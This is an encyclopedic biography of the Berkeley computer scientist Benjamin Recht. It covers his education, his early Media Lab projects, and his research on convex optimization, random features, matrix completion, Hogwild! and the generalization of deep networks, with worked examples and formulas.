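# Benjamin Recht: career, research and public writing

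## Education in Chicago and at the MIT Media Lab, to 2006

Benjamin Recht is a professor of electrical engineering and computer sciences at the University of California, Berkeley. He studies optimization, the mathematics of finding the best choice under stated limits, and machine learning, in which a computer works out a rule from examples instead of following one written by a programmer. He also writes for a wider public, mostly as a sceptic, about artificial intelligence, forecasting and handing decisions over to computers.

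Recht earned a bachelor's degree from the University of Chicago in 2000, then a master's in 2002 and a doctorate in 2006 from the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He next went to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech); *Benjamin Recht*, his entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, lists the Center for the Mathematics of Information there as an affiliation. He then joined the University of Wisconsin–Madison, where he was an assistant professor of computer sciences when he won a Sloan Fellowship, as reported in the university's *Two UW-Madison researchers awarded prestigious Sloan Fellowships*. He moved to Berkeley in about 2013. A 2016 interview, O'Reilly's *Chapter 5. Benjamin Recht*, introduces him as an associate professor in two Berkeley departments, one of them statistics. By 2026 he was a full professor, according to a speaker's biography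 from the University of Chicago.

### The ideas behind the work

Fitting a model to data means picking, from a family of formulas, the one that comes closest to the data. For example, three flats of 40, 60 and 80 square metres might rent for 900, 1,200 and 1,500 euros, and the family might be every rule of the form rent = a + b × area. The fitted rule uses the a and b that minimise the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and actual rents. Here a = 300 and b = 15 bring that sum to zero.

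Zero error on the three known flats proves little, because the rule is meant to estimate the rent of a fourth. Generalization is how well a model fitted to one set of data performs on new data. Infinitely many curves pass through the three points, including one that rises to a million euros at 70 square metres, and the three rents alone give no reason to prefer the straight line. Recht's doctoral thesis, *Convex Modeling with Priors* (2006), sets out a standard remedy, which is to add to the total error a penalty that grows with the roughness of the function. The penalty favours a smooth function among those that fit about equally well.

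Convex optimization means minimizing a bowl-shaped function over a set without dents, so that any local minimum is the global one. For example, a search that always moves downhill on the function (w − 3)², in small enough steps, ends at w = 3 wherever it starts. On a function with two valleys of unequal depth, the same search may stop in the shallower one. A set has no dents if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, as it does in a disk. Recht points out that the whole numbers fail this test, since the point halfway between 1 and 2 is not a whole number, and this is one reason why problems that require yes-or-no answers can be much harder than problems that allow anything in between.

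Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) fits a model by making many small corrections, each computed from one or a few data points. Each step takes less computation than in plain gradient descent, which goes through all the data before every step. For example, if the model is y = w × x with w at 2, and SGD draws the data point x = 1, y = 3, the model predicts 2, which is too low. SGD then raises w a little, say to 2.2, and draws another point. Any one correction may move w in the wrong direction, but the errors tend to average out over many corrections.

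Straight lines do not fit everything. A kernel method is a way to fit curved relationships by comparing every pair of data points with a similarity function, the kernel. One common kernel equals 1 for two identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart, so that with suitable settings a prediction for a flat of 62 square metres leans mostly on the known flat of 60. The fitted function is a weighted sum of similarities,

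f(x) = c₁k(x₁, x) + … + cₙk(xₙ, x),

where k is the kernel, x₁ to xₙ are the known points and c₁ to cₙ are the weights. If K is the table of similarities between all pairs of known points, y the list of known answers and λ the strength of the roughness penalty, the best weights for squared error are c = (K + λI)⁻¹y, with I the identity matrix. That is one system of linear equations, so the problem stays convex although the curve bends. The trouble is the size of K. A thousand points need a million entries, and ten times the points need a hundred times the entries, a cost that Recht and the machine learning researcher Ali Rahimi later attacked with random features.

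### Quantum control, a glass token and a musical table

Recht's first subject at the Media Lab was how to preserve quantum states, the topic of his master's thesis, *Spingineering* (2002), which the physicist Neil Gershenfeld supervised. A quantum computer stores information in these states, but contact with the outside world destroys their correlations (decoherence) and drains their energy (relaxation). The known defence, error correction, spreads the information over redundant quantum bits, and Recht objected that quantum bits are scarce. He proposed instead to keep the same number of bits and apply well-chosen unitary operations, which are reversible and which quantum systems perform naturally.

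The framework comes from control theory, the study of how to steer a system towards a desired behaviour. Recht introduces it with the example of heating a living room, where the furnace is the controller, the thermostat is the sensor, and the room is the system to keep at a constant temperature. The main scheme in the thesis is "open loop", meaning that the operations follow a fixed plan and nobody measures the system along the way. Unitary operations cannot undo relaxation in general, because relaxation is irreversible and they neither cool a system nor change its entropy (its disorder). But they can repeatedly return certain states to where they were, and Recht showed that for a single spin, the simplest quantum system, some family of states can always be preserved in this way. He tested the idea by nuclear magnetic resonance, which reads the spins of atomic nuclei in a magnetic field.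 *Using unitary operations to preserve quantum states in the presence of relaxation*, the accompanying paper by Recht, Maguire and colleagues (2002), describes the method as preserving "particular" states, not every state a computer might store.

*Physical One-Way Functions*, published in *Science* in September 2002, describes a one-way function that uses a physical object instead of arithmetic. A one-way function is easy to compute but very hard to reverse, as when multiplying two large primes is much faster than recovering them from the product. The object is a clear epoxy token containing tiny glass spheres, which costs pennies to make, according to MIT News' *New approach to secure digital information developed at MIT Center for Bits and Atoms*. Laser light shone through the token produces a speckle pattern, which software reduces to a string of bits that serves as a key. According to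 Scientific American, shifting one sphere by less than a micron changes about half the bits, so a forger would have to copy the position of every sphere more precisely than any manufacturing process of the time allowed.

The group made four tokens and read each from 144 angles, which gave 576 keys of 2,400 bits. Two unrelated keys differed on average in half their bits, as two random strings would. When the same token was reread from the same angle after ordinary handling, about a quarter of the bits changed, so a terminal has to accept near matches. The researchers estimated that a terminal that allowed up to 41 percent of the bits to differ would reject a genuine token about once in a hundred readings, and that readings from additional angles would reduce this error. Having many angles also makes it possible to use an untrusted terminal, because a bank can record some pairs of angle and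 key in advance, ask for the key at one of those angles, and never use that pair again.

The lead author, Ravikanth Pappu, had written a doctoral dissertation at MIT on the idea, which did not originate with Recht. Pappu (2000) writes in *Physical One-Way Functions* that such devices are now called physical unclonable functions. Recht, still a graduate student, was the second of four authors.

Recht built Audiopad, an electronic instrument that a musician plays by moving objects on a table, with James Patten and Hiroshi Ishii, who were also at the Media Lab. In *Audiopad*, Patten, Recht and Ishii describe a grid of antennas that tracks the tagged objects, and software that turns their positions into sound and graphics. Each object stands for a music track or a microphone. The player gives each one a set of recorded samples, then moves or turns it to change the volume and effects. Patten and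 Recht showed the instrument in 2003 at Ars Electronica, an Austrian festival of art and technology, and described it in the festival's catalogue (Patten and Recht, 2003, *Audiopad*). A later paper by Patten, Ishii and Recht, *Interaction Techniques for Musical Performance with Tabletop Tangible Interfaces*, compares Audiopad, which plays and alters loops, with the reacTable, a tabletop instrument that builds sounds out of modules.

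*Ben Recht's Publications* lists other publications from these years, including work on sound textures with Brian Whitman and on distributed control with Raffaello D'Andrea, whom Recht later thanked as a mentor. The first machine learning paper on the list dates from 2004.

### The doctoral thesis

MIT lists the thesis, Recht (2006), under Media Arts and Sciences, the same programme as his master's, and Gershenfeld again supervised it. The readers were John Doyle, a control theorist at Caltech, and Pablo Parrilo, an MIT specialist in optimization. Recht argues that a person who can state a modelling problem as goals and constraints can leave much of the rest to convex optimization, which will supply an algorithm. He says the thesis's contribution lies mainly in posing problems well.

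In the thesis, a "prior" is something the modeller knows before seeing the data. Labelled data (measurements that come with the right answer) take a lot of work to collect because somebody has to supply the answers, while unlabelled measurements often take almost none. Ordinary fitting uses only the labelled data. Recht's approach also uses the unlabelled measurements, treating their missing answers as further unknowns and solving for them together with the function, with a prior about what sort of answers to expect.

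One such prior is that every answer is a yes or a no, which turns the task into sorting points into two groups. Recht proves that the exact problem is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm is expected, and replaces it with a convex approximation. On a standard test set called ionosphere, the approximation sorted 90 percent of the points correctly, against 57 percent for Normalized Cuts, a popular method that Recht showed to be overly sensitive to outliers. On one of the breast cancer sets, both scored 91 percent. Recht's method was slow, taking about five minutes for two thousand points.

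Another prior concerns motion, with Audiopad as the example. A tag on the table produces ten antenna readings at each instant, which the software has to convert into a position. The readings rise and fall in waves even when the tag moves in a straight line. Working out the conversion had previously taken a physical model of the device and a lot of trial and error. Recht wanted to learn it from data with almost no labels.

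What he knew in advance was that a tag has mass and does not jump. In the motion model, the next position is the present position plus a multiple of the velocity, the next velocity is the present velocity plus a multiple of the acceleration, and some random noise enters at each step. For each of the two coordinates on the table, the method then minimizes

Σₜ (f(xₜ) − uₜ)² + λₖ‖f‖² + λ_d D(u).

Here xₜ stands for the ten readings at time t, uₜ for the unknown coordinate of the tag at that time, and f for the function that converts readings into the coordinate. The first term makes the function agree with the path, and the second is the roughness penalty. D(u) measures how far the path departs from the motion model, and λₖ and λ_d set the strength of the two penalties. At the few moments when the true position is known, uₜ must equal it. Every term is a sum of squares, so the problem is convex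 and can be solved as a set of linear equations.

A handful of labels is enough because one smooth function has to turn thousands of successive readings into a plausible path, which rules out most candidates before any labels are used. A wrong function would usually make the tag jump around the table as the readings change, and the motion term penalizes such paths. The labels then mainly fix the orientation and scale of the coordinates.

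Recht placed a tag on each of the table's four corners and recorded the readings, which gave the four labelled locations. He then swept the tag over the surface for about 400 seconds and kept about 3,600 unlabelled measurements. The computation took 90 seconds. The root-mean-square distance between the recovered path and the reference path was about 1.3 centimetres, with the largest errors outside the rectangle formed by the four corners. The reference path came from the old hand-built conversion, so part of that distance may come from errors in the reference.

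The comparisons matter more than the 1.3 centimetres. The same kernel method failed to recover the path when it used only the four labelled points. A rival method used the unlabelled points too, but relied on similarities between readings. It squeezed the path towards the middle and folded part of it over, and adding information about which readings were neighbours in time barely helped. So the gain came from the assumption about motion, not just from more data. Recht also ran the learned function on new paths and judged the traces by eye, a check he calls subjective.

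The motion model does not have to be right in detail. In a simulated test, the moving point bounced off the walls of a rectangle, which the model does not allow for, and the method still recovered its path. It also followed a speaker's lips through a 2,000-frame video after Recht had marked the mouth in five frames. With a cheap sensor that detects a hand near a resistive sheet, he used no labels. Two hundred unlabelled samples, gathered in 30 seconds, gave the shape of the hand's path about as accurately as a conventional calibration that required nearly an hour of data collection, although the path came out rotated because there were no labels to fix its orientation.

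The last of the priors is used to find functions that have the same value at every data point. For points on a sphere, distance from the centre is one such function. Recht complained that existing methods for finding such shapes failed on the sphere, one of the simplest examples.

Much of this was joint work. In his master's thesis, Recht thanked Rahimi for discussions, and in his doctoral thesis he wrote that most of the results came from their joint papers or from "late nights of brainstorming and coding (with some bickering)". The two published a 2004 paper on the flaw in Normalized Cuts and papers from 2005 to 2007, two of them with the computer vision researcher Trevor Darrell, on learning motion from video and other time series. Patten supplied the hardware and the time for the tag measurements. Recht also thanked Parrilo for advice on the doctoral thesis and for "the score of papers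 we still have left in the queue". One of those, a paper on rank minimization with Maryam Fazel, became a foundation of Recht's work at Caltech.

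## Caltech and Wisconsin, about 2006 to 2013

Recht was a postdoctoral fellow at Caltech's Center for the Mathematics of Information, according to the biography in Georgia Tech's *Machine Learning Seminar Fall 2018*. His slides for a lecture on 30 March 2009, *Sparsity, Rank, and All That*, still list that address. A paper from October 2009 lists the University of Wisconsin–Madison instead, so he changed jobs between those dates. He stayed at Wisconsin until about 2013. According to his own publication list, his most frequent co-authors there included Robert Nowak (six papers) and Christopher Ré (five).

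Recht's years at Wisconsin brought him two early-career awards. He received a Sloan Fellowship, worth $50,000 over two years, in February 2012, as one of 126 fellows that year by the University of Wisconsin–Madison's count. He also won the Presidential Early Career Award for Scientists and Engineers (PECASE), the US government's highest honor for early-career researchers. The White House's *President Obama Honors Outstanding Early-Career Scientists* lists him among 102 winners, under the National Science Foundation and Wisconsin. This announcement most likely dates from 2013, since it places the award ceremony "in the coming year" and the White House's *Inspiring the Next Generation of Innovators* (2014) reports that the ceremony took place on 14 April 2014.

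### Random features

Random features avoid the huge table of similarities that an exact kernel method needs. In 2007 Rahimi and Recht, in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, proposed computing a short list of random numbers from each point separately, and giving those numbers to an ordinary linear model. One version of the list is

z(x) = √(2/D) · cos(Wx + b).

Here x is a data point with d measurements, W is a table of random numbers with D rows and d columns, and b is a list of D random angles between 0 and 2π. The cosine applies to each of the D results. The user draws W and b once and uses them for every point.

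Multiplying the features of two points together, number by number, and adding up the products gives roughly the kernel. To see why, take one row ω of W and its angle b. A standard identity for cosines gives

2 cos(ω·x + b) cos(ω·y + b) = cos(ω·(x − y)) + cos(ω·(x + y) + 2b).

Because b is random, the last term averages to zero, leaving a cosine wave that depends only on the difference between the points. Many common kernels also depend only on that difference. Bochner's theorem shows that each of these kernels, when scaled to equal 1 for identical points, is an average of such cosine waves over some probability distribution of ω. For the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/2), that distribution is the standard bell curve, so the products approximate the Gaussian kernel if the entries of W are drawn from it.

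For example, the Gaussian kernel is 0.61 for two points one unit apart on a line. Three draws of ω might be 0.5, −1.2 and 0.3. Their cosines are 0.88, 0.36 and 0.96, which average 0.73, and more draws would bring the average closer to 0.61. This example leaves out the term with b. Rahimi and Recht's printed algorithm does too, because it uses a cosine and a sine for each draw, which makes the term cancel exactly. In that version, the chance of an error of ε or more for a given pair is at most 2 exp(−Dε²/2). With 1,000 draws, the chance of an error of 0.1 or more is therefore at most about 1.3 percent. Keeping the error small for all pairs at once takes more draws, but how many depends on the number of measurements per point and the spread of the data, not on the number of points.

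With N data points, the exact method stores N² similarities and solves N equations, which takes time proportional to N³. Using random features means storing N × D numbers and solving D equations, which takes time proportional to N × D². Predicting a new point also takes fewer multiplications, about D × d instead of N × d, and the user no longer has to keep the data.

Rahimi and Recht also tried features based on random grids, in which two points count as similar if they often fall into the same cell. The table gives the error on test data and the computing time for four datasets.

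| Dataset (training points) | Random cosines | Random grids | Exact method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU (6,500) | 3.6%, 20 seconds | 5.3%, 3 minutes | 11%, 31 seconds |
| Census (18,000) | 5%, 36 seconds | 7.5%, 19 minutes | 9%, 13 minutes |
| Adult (32,000) | 14.9%, 9 seconds | 15.3%, 1.5 minutes | 15.1%, 7 minutes |
| Forest Cover (522,000) | 11.6%, 71 minutes | 2.2%, 25 minutes | 2.2%, 44 hours |

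On Forest Cover, the cosines had five times the error of the exact method. Rahimi and Recht argued that smooth functions suit interpolation, but that some tasks require the model to memorize many examples, which the grids do better because they preserve which points are close together. On another dataset, of 4.9 million points, an exact method trained on a small sample took less than a second, while the cosines took 1.5 minutes. They warned that this dataset is a poor test of scale, since 50 of its points are enough for an error of about 8 percent. The paper won the 2017 Test of Time Award at NIPS, the machine learning conference now named NeurIPS. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) describes the argument that Rahimi's acceptance speech started.

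### Filling in a table with missing entries

In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million for better predictions of its customers' film ratings, and Recht was one of many researchers who experimented with the data. It consisted of 100 million ratings of 17,770 films by 480,189 customers, out of more than 8 billion possible ratings. The task was to predict some of the missing ratings.

A small table shows what makes this possible. Suppose three viewers rate films out of ten, and five of the nine ratings are available:

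| | Film A | Film B | Film C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewer 1 | 2 | 3 | ? |
| Viewer 2 | 4 | ? | 2 |
| Viewer 3 | ? | 9 | ? |

Without an assumption, the gaps could hold anything. If the table has rank one, every row is a multiple of the same pattern. Viewer 2 rated film A twice as high as viewer 1 did, so viewer 2's row is double viewer 1's. That makes viewer 2's rating of film B a 6 and viewer 1's rating of film C a 1. Viewer 3 rated film B three times as high as viewer 1 did, so viewer 3's row is 6, 9, 3. Five ratings were just enough, because an n × n table of rank r depends on r(2n − r) independent numbers, which is five here. If the 9 were missing too, no method could fill in viewer 3's row.

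Describing real tastes takes more than one pattern. Finding the table of lowest rank that agrees with the known entries is NP-hard, but the nuclear norm is a convex substitute for the rank. Any table is a sum of independent patterns, each with a strength, called its singular value. The rank is the number of nonzero strengths and the nuclear norm is their sum, so a table with strengths 5, 3 and 0 has rank 2 and nuclear norm 8. Fazel had earlier proposed minimizing the nuclear norm, and in practice this often produced tables of very low rank.

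A later, more readable account by Candès and Recht (2012), also titled *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization*, gives a geometric reason. The tables whose nuclear norm is at most 1 form a solid, and its extreme points, which lie on sharp edges like those of a cylinder, are tables of rank one. If the solid grows until it touches the set of tables that match the known entries, the point of contact tends to lie on a sharp edge, where the rank is low.

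In *Guaranteed Minimum-Rank Solutions of Linear Matrix Equations via Nuclear Norm Minimization*, Recht, Fazel and Parrilo (2007) were the first to prove when minimizing the nuclear norm, as a substitute for minimizing rank, finds the table of lowest rank. The known facts are weighted sums of the table's entries. Their condition, the restricted isometry property, requires the list of sums to have about the same overall magnitude as the table, for every table of low rank. Two different low-rank tables then cannot produce the same sums, because their difference would have fairly low rank but sums that are all zero, which the condition forbids. A strong enough version of the condition guarantees that minimizing the nuclear norm finds the right table.

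Checking this condition for a given set of equations is at least as hard as the original problem. But Recht, Fazel and Parrilo proved that equations with random weights almost always satisfy it, provided that their number is at least a constant times r(m + n) log(mn) for an m × n table. This result does not cover film ratings, because a rating reveals only one entry, whereas a random weighted sum carries some information about every entry. In the original *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization* (2008), Emmanuel Candès and Recht called this a "serious impediment" and took a different approach. Candès was a pioneer of compressed sensing, which reconstructs a signal from few measurements when most of its components are zero.

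Their theorem has two main assumptions besides low rank. One is that the known entries lie at random places, and the other is that no row or column is too unusual. A table with a 1 in one corner and zeros elsewhere has rank one, but somebody who sees a random 90 percent of it will see only zeros one time in ten, and will have no reason to guess the 1. Candès and Recht measure this danger by the coherence,

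μ(U) = (n/r) · maxᵢ ‖P_U eᵢ‖².

U is the space spanned by the table's columns, eᵢ is a list with a 1 in place i and zeros elsewhere, and P_U eᵢ is the part of eᵢ that lies in U. The coherence ranges from 1, when the patterns are spread evenly, to n/r, when a pattern sits in a single row. The theorem assumes that the coherence is at most μ₀ for both the columns and the rows. It also assumes that, with every nonzero strength set to 1, the table's largest entry is at most μ₁√r/n. For ranks up to n^(1/5)/μ₀, minimizing the nuclear norm then recovers all the missing entries without error, with probability at least 1 − cn^(−β), if the number m of known entries satisfies

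m ≥ C μ₀ n^(6/5) r β log n.

C and c are constants, and β can be any number above 2. For higher ranks, the exponent of n rises to 5/4. A table with a million rows and a million columns has a trillion entries, but n^(6/5) log n is only about 220 million. That figure must still be multiplied by the rank, the coherence, β and C, whose value the theorem does not specify.

The proof looks for a certificate, a table Y that is zero wherever the entry of the true table M is missing, and that satisfies

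‖X‖* ≥ ‖M‖* + ⟨Y, X − M⟩

for every table X. Here ‖X‖* is the nuclear norm, and ⟨Y, X − M⟩ means multiplying the two tables entry by entry and adding up. If X agrees with M on the known entries, X − M is zero there, and Y is zero everywhere else. The last term therefore vanishes, and X cannot have a smaller nuclear norm than M. A slightly stricter condition on Y makes M the only solution. The hard part is to prove that a suitable Y almost always exists when the known entries lie at random places.

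Recht (2009), in *A Simpler Approach to Matrix Completion*, found a shorter proof and a better bound. For a table with n₁ rows and at least as many columns, n₂, it is enough to know

m ≥ 32 max(μ₁², μ₀) r (n₁ + n₂) β log²(2n₂)

entries, for some β above 1, which again controls the probability of failure. The extra power of n is gone, and the constant is explicit. Candès and the mathematician Terence Tao had already proved that the number of entries must be at least of the order μ₀ n r log n, so there is little room for improvement beyond the constant and one logarithm. The proof is simpler because Recht allowed the same entry to come up twice in the random sample. Repeats can only make failure more likely, so a guarantee for this kind of sampling also holds without repeats. Each draw is now independent of the others, and an inequality based on work in quantum information theory limits how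 far a sum of independent random tables can stray from its average. Candès and Tao's proof had needed more than 30 pages of intricate calculations.

Even this bound requires about 3 billion ratings in the most favourable case, with rank one and μ₀ = μ₁ = 1, which is thirty times as many as Netflix supplied. The method can succeed with fewer entries than the theory requires, and Candès and Recht's experiments on 50 × 50 tables suggested that their own bound was higher than necessary. But the Netflix data also do not meet the theory's assumptions. Customers choose which films to watch and rate, so the known entries are not randomly placed, and tastes fit a few patterns only approximately.

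In a 2012 Wisconsin Institute for Discovery interview, *Tackling ‘Netflix Problem,’ WID Researcher Snags Lagrange Prize*, Recht answered "No" when asked whether he had solved the Netflix problem. He said the work had confirmed that filling in the missing entries was possible, and that its algorithm turned out to be the one used by the first person to publish on the prize. He said practical problems involving people needed between 25 and 100 known entries per person. He also offered a rule of thumb, without giving figures to support it, that in about nine cases out of ten nothing beats a simple algorithm with plenty of data.

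Competitors favoured a simple algorithm that writes the table as the product of two thin tables, with r numbers for each customer and r for each film. When r is ten, this takes about 5 million numbers for the Netflix data instead of 8.5 billion. Candès and Recht explain that, if r is large enough, choosing thin tables that match the known entries while keeping the sum of their squared entries small is equivalent to minimizing the nuclear norm. The new problem is not convex, but the approach worked well, and the team that won the Netflix Prize used it as part of its system.

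Candès and Recht received the 2012 Lagrange Prize in Continuous Optimization for their 2008 paper, published in a journal in 2009. Two mathematical societies award the prize every three years for a paper from the preceding six years, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Computer science professor lands prestigious award for optimization paper*. In 2015 Recht, by then at Berkeley, won the $15,000 William O. Baker Award of the US National Academy of Sciences. The citation highlights his work with Candès, Fazel and Parrilo on matrix completion and the nuclear norm, as reproduced in Helen Wright's *Computer Scientist Recipient of 2015 NAS William O. Baker Award* (2015).

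### Hogwild!

Stochastic gradient descent is a natural way to fit the two thin tables, because each rating gives a small correction to the numbers for one customer and one film. But each correction starts from the result of the one before, so the work is hard to share among several processors. The usual solution was a lock, which lets one processor change the model while the others wait. When a correction is quick to compute, the processors spend most of their time waiting.

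In *HOGWILD!* (2011), Niu, Recht, Ré and Stephen Wright, all in Wisconsin's computer sciences department, removed the locks. The processors share one copy of the model in memory. Each processor repeatedly picks a data point at random, reads the numbers in the model that the point involves, computes a correction and adds it to those numbers, without checking what the others are doing. The hardware completes each addition without interruption, but another processor may have changed the numbers since they were read, so the correction may be out of date.

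This does little harm if the problem is sparse, meaning each data point involves only a small part of the model. With film ratings, two processors interfere only if they are working on the same customer or film. Even then, an outdated correction usually points in roughly the right direction, and later corrections can make up for the error. Ré compares rare conflicts to noise in an interview with Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, *How a “Crazy Idea” Overturned the Conventional Rules of Machine Learning* (2020).

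The theorem in the paper makes this precise. Compared with a single processor, the number of steps that guarantees a given accuracy grows by a factor of about

1 + 6τρ + 6τ²Ω√Δ.

τ is the longest delay, counted in updates, between computing a correction and using it, and it grows with the number of processors. Ω is the largest number of model entries that any data point involves, Δ is the largest share of data points that involve the same entry, and ρ is the largest share that overlap with any one data point. If the factor stays close to 1, ten processors work nearly ten times as fast as one.

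Niu and colleagues tested the method with ten processor cores on text classification, matrix completion and dividing images and web data into groups. They compared it mainly with a round-robin scheme, in which processors take turns to update the model. For 20 passes through the Netflix data, Hogwild! took 301 seconds and round robin took 2,569, with almost identical test errors. Hogwild! was between 1.8 and 8.5 times as fast as round robin in the five direct comparisons, although the abstract describes the gain over locking as an order of magnitude. Compared with a single processor, Hogwild! was about three times as fast on the text data, more than four times on a medical scan and nine times on the web data. It took just over two and a half hours on a matrix completion problem with 2 billion known entries, which round robin was too slow to finish in a reasonable time.

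The proof covers less than the experiments do. It assumes that the function to be minimized is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount, but the version of matrix completion in the experiments is not convex. It also assumes that each processor changes one randomly chosen entry at a time and draws data points with replacement, whereas the actual program changes all the relevant entries and uses each data point once per pass. Even without these differences, the formula would not guarantee a speed-up on the Netflix data. Popular films have so many ratings that Δ is 0.0023, and a delay of only ten updates puts the last term above 28.

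The argument from sparsity fails when every data point involves the same entries, because the processors then interfere constantly. The text data came close to this, with at least one feature present in every example (Δ = 1), and its speed-up was the smallest reported, though still threefold. Niu and colleagues suggested updating such common entries only occasionally, perhaps once in a thousand steps. The advantage over round robin also disappeared in their test once each correction took more than about a millisecond to compute, because waiting for a turn was then a small part of the total time.

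NeurIPS (2020) gave Hogwild! the 2020 Test of Time Award for showing how to run stochastic gradient descent in parallel without locks while keeping strong performance guarantees. The organizers listed the 12 most-cited papers from the 2009 to 2011 conferences and asked 64 senior members of the program committee to vote. Stephen Wright, who later co-wrote a textbook with Recht, said that parallel methods of this kind had become "ubiquitous" (Pavlic, 2020, *Professor Stephen Wright Announced Winner of the Test of Time Award*). Ré said that Google's Downpour SGD had followed on from Hogwild!, and that he and his colleagues later proved that weaker conditions were enough.

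## Research at Berkeley on deep learning, benchmarks and control, about 2013 to 2021

Recht was still listing new papers on his Wisconsin web page in 2013. By January 2015, according to Wright, he was an assistant professor of electrical engineering, computer science and statistics at Berkeley, and by 2016 he was an associate professor. At Wisconsin he had mostly proved when a method succeeds, but at Berkeley he and his co-authors more often tested other researchers' assumptions, such as that a model able to memorize its data will fail on new data, or that years of competition on one test set must make its results unreliable.

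### Fitting random labels

A deep neural network passes data through several layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as ReLU, which is max(z, 0). SGD sets the weights. By 2016 many networks had far more weights than training examples, yet they classified new images well. Conventional theory offered no guarantee that models this flexible would do so unless something constrained them.

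In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio, Moritz Hardt, Oriol Vinyals and Recht tested the usual explanations of generalization by giving networks data from which there was nothing to learn. Zhang was then an intern at the research group Google Brain, where Recht also did his part of the work. The paper won a best paper award at the 2017 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

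They used CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. They replaced every training label with a random one, so a photograph of a cat might be labeled a truck, and trained the same networks with the same settings. The table shows the percentage of images that each network classified correctly when trained without deliberate limits on its flexibility. Guessing would score 10 percent.

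| Network (weights) | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (1.65 million) | 100 | 85.8 | 100 | 9.8 |
| Small AlexNet (1.39 million) | 100 | 76.1 | 99.8 | 9.9 |
| Plain network, three hidden layers (1.74 million) | 100 | 52.4 | 100 | 10.5 |
| Plain network, one hidden layer (1.21 million) | 100 | 50.5 | 99.3 | 10.6 |

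The networks memorized the random labels almost perfectly, and training took only a little longer. On ImageNet, a benchmark with about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2 percent of the random labels and then scored 0.11 percent on the test images, which is about chance. Networks could also fit images of pure noise, and they started to do so sooner than with random labels on real photographs, perhaps because noise images differ more from one another than photographs of the same class do. When only some of the labels were random, test error rose steadily with their share, so the networks learned the pattern in the correct labels while memorizing the random ones.

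The experiment rules out explanations that depend only on what a network is able to fit. One standard measure of this ability is the Rademacher complexity,

R = E[ maxₕ (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ].

Here x₁ to xₙ are the training images, and each σᵢ is +1 or −1, decided by a coin toss. The maximum is over every rule h that the network can represent, with its yes-or-no answers also written as +1 and −1, and E is the average over coin tosses. R is close to 0 if no rule can match the coin tosses much better than chance, and equals 1 if, however the coins land, some rule matches every toss. A small R guarantees good generalization. For networks that can fit random labels, R is about 1, which guarantees nothing. The VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that a family of rules can label in every possible way, gives no useful guarantee for these networks for the same reason.

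Uniform stability measures how much a trained model can change if one training example is replaced. It depends only on the training method, so it has the same value for true and random labels and cannot explain why only the true ones lead to good predictions. This limitation applies to a 2016 analysis by Recht, Hardt and Yoram Singer, which used uniform stability to bound the generalization error of SGD in terms of the number of steps it takes. Zhang and colleagues call that analysis "rather pessimistic" for networks, because it allows only a few passes through the data.

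Explicit regularization (deliberate constraints such as the roughness penalty in Recht's thesis) explains only part of the networks' success. Removing all of it lowered Inception's accuracy on ImageNet from 77.8 to 59.8 percent, which is a large loss in practice, but the lower figure is still far above the 0.1 percent expected from guessing. Most of the networks could also fit random labels when trained with a penalty on large weights, although the small AlexNet could not.

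Zhang and colleagues also proved that a ReLU network with two layers and 2n + d weights can fit any labels for n different points with d measurements each. The proof projects the points onto a line, where they have positions x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ, and places one threshold bⱼ just before each of them. The network computes

c(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ max(x − bⱼ, 0).

At the first point only the first term is nonzero, so w₁ can be chosen to give the right answer there. At the second point one more term is nonzero, and its weight w₂ can be chosen to give the right answer there without changing the answer at the first point, and so on. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 numbers per image, about 103,000 weights are enough, far fewer than any network in the table has.

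The experiment leaves open whether SGD tends to end at solutions that generalize, even though others fit the data equally well. Suppose a linear model has two weights, and the only data point is x = (1, 2) with the answer 5. The weights (1, 2) fit it exactly, since 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, but so do (5, 0) and infinitely many others. Each SGD correction adds a multiple of x to the weights, so if they start at (0, 0), they stay on the line through (0, 0) and (1, 2) and end at (1, 2). Of all the exact fits, this one has the smallest norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

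With more data, the same reasoning leads to a kernel method without a roughness penalty. On MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, it fitted every training label and still had a test error of only 1.2 percent. The smallest norm does not fully explain this low error, because preprocessing the images halved the error while raising the norm from about 220 to 390.

### Later explanations

The five authors published an updated version in 2021 as *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*. They proposed a test that any measure of generalization must give different results for natural and random labels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly concludes that useful guarantees must account for something besides the architecture, such as the size of the weights, the data or the training method.

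Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, replied that generalization never needed rethinking, because a result known for decades passes the test. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new data ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

P(h) is the weight given to each possible model h before seeing the data, and the weights add up to at most 1. The number of possible models does not appear in the formula. If P favours models with short descriptions, ln(1/P(h)) is at most about C ln 2 + 2 ln C for a model that compresses to C bits.

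For example, suppose a network fits all 50,000 training labels of CIFAR-10 and compresses to 10,000 bits. With δ = 0.05, its error on new images is at most about 26 percent. Random labels for the same images contain about 166,000 bits, so a network that reproduces them will almost never compress to much less. The upper limit on its error then exceeds 100 percent and guarantees nothing. Wilson cites a real network with millions of weights for which this approach gave an upper limit of 16.6 percent on CIFAR-10. He also reproduced the random-label results with a kernel-based model, which suggests that they are not unique to deep learning.

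Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, doubt that appeals to simplicity explain much. The classical theorems concern the size of a family of models, whereas the newer accounts concern the simplicity of individual models, and a model with a short description in one code may have a long one in another. A theorem supports Wilson's formula for any code fixed in advance. But the formula does not explain why networks trained on photographs have short descriptions in the codes that people use, so the objection stands on that point.

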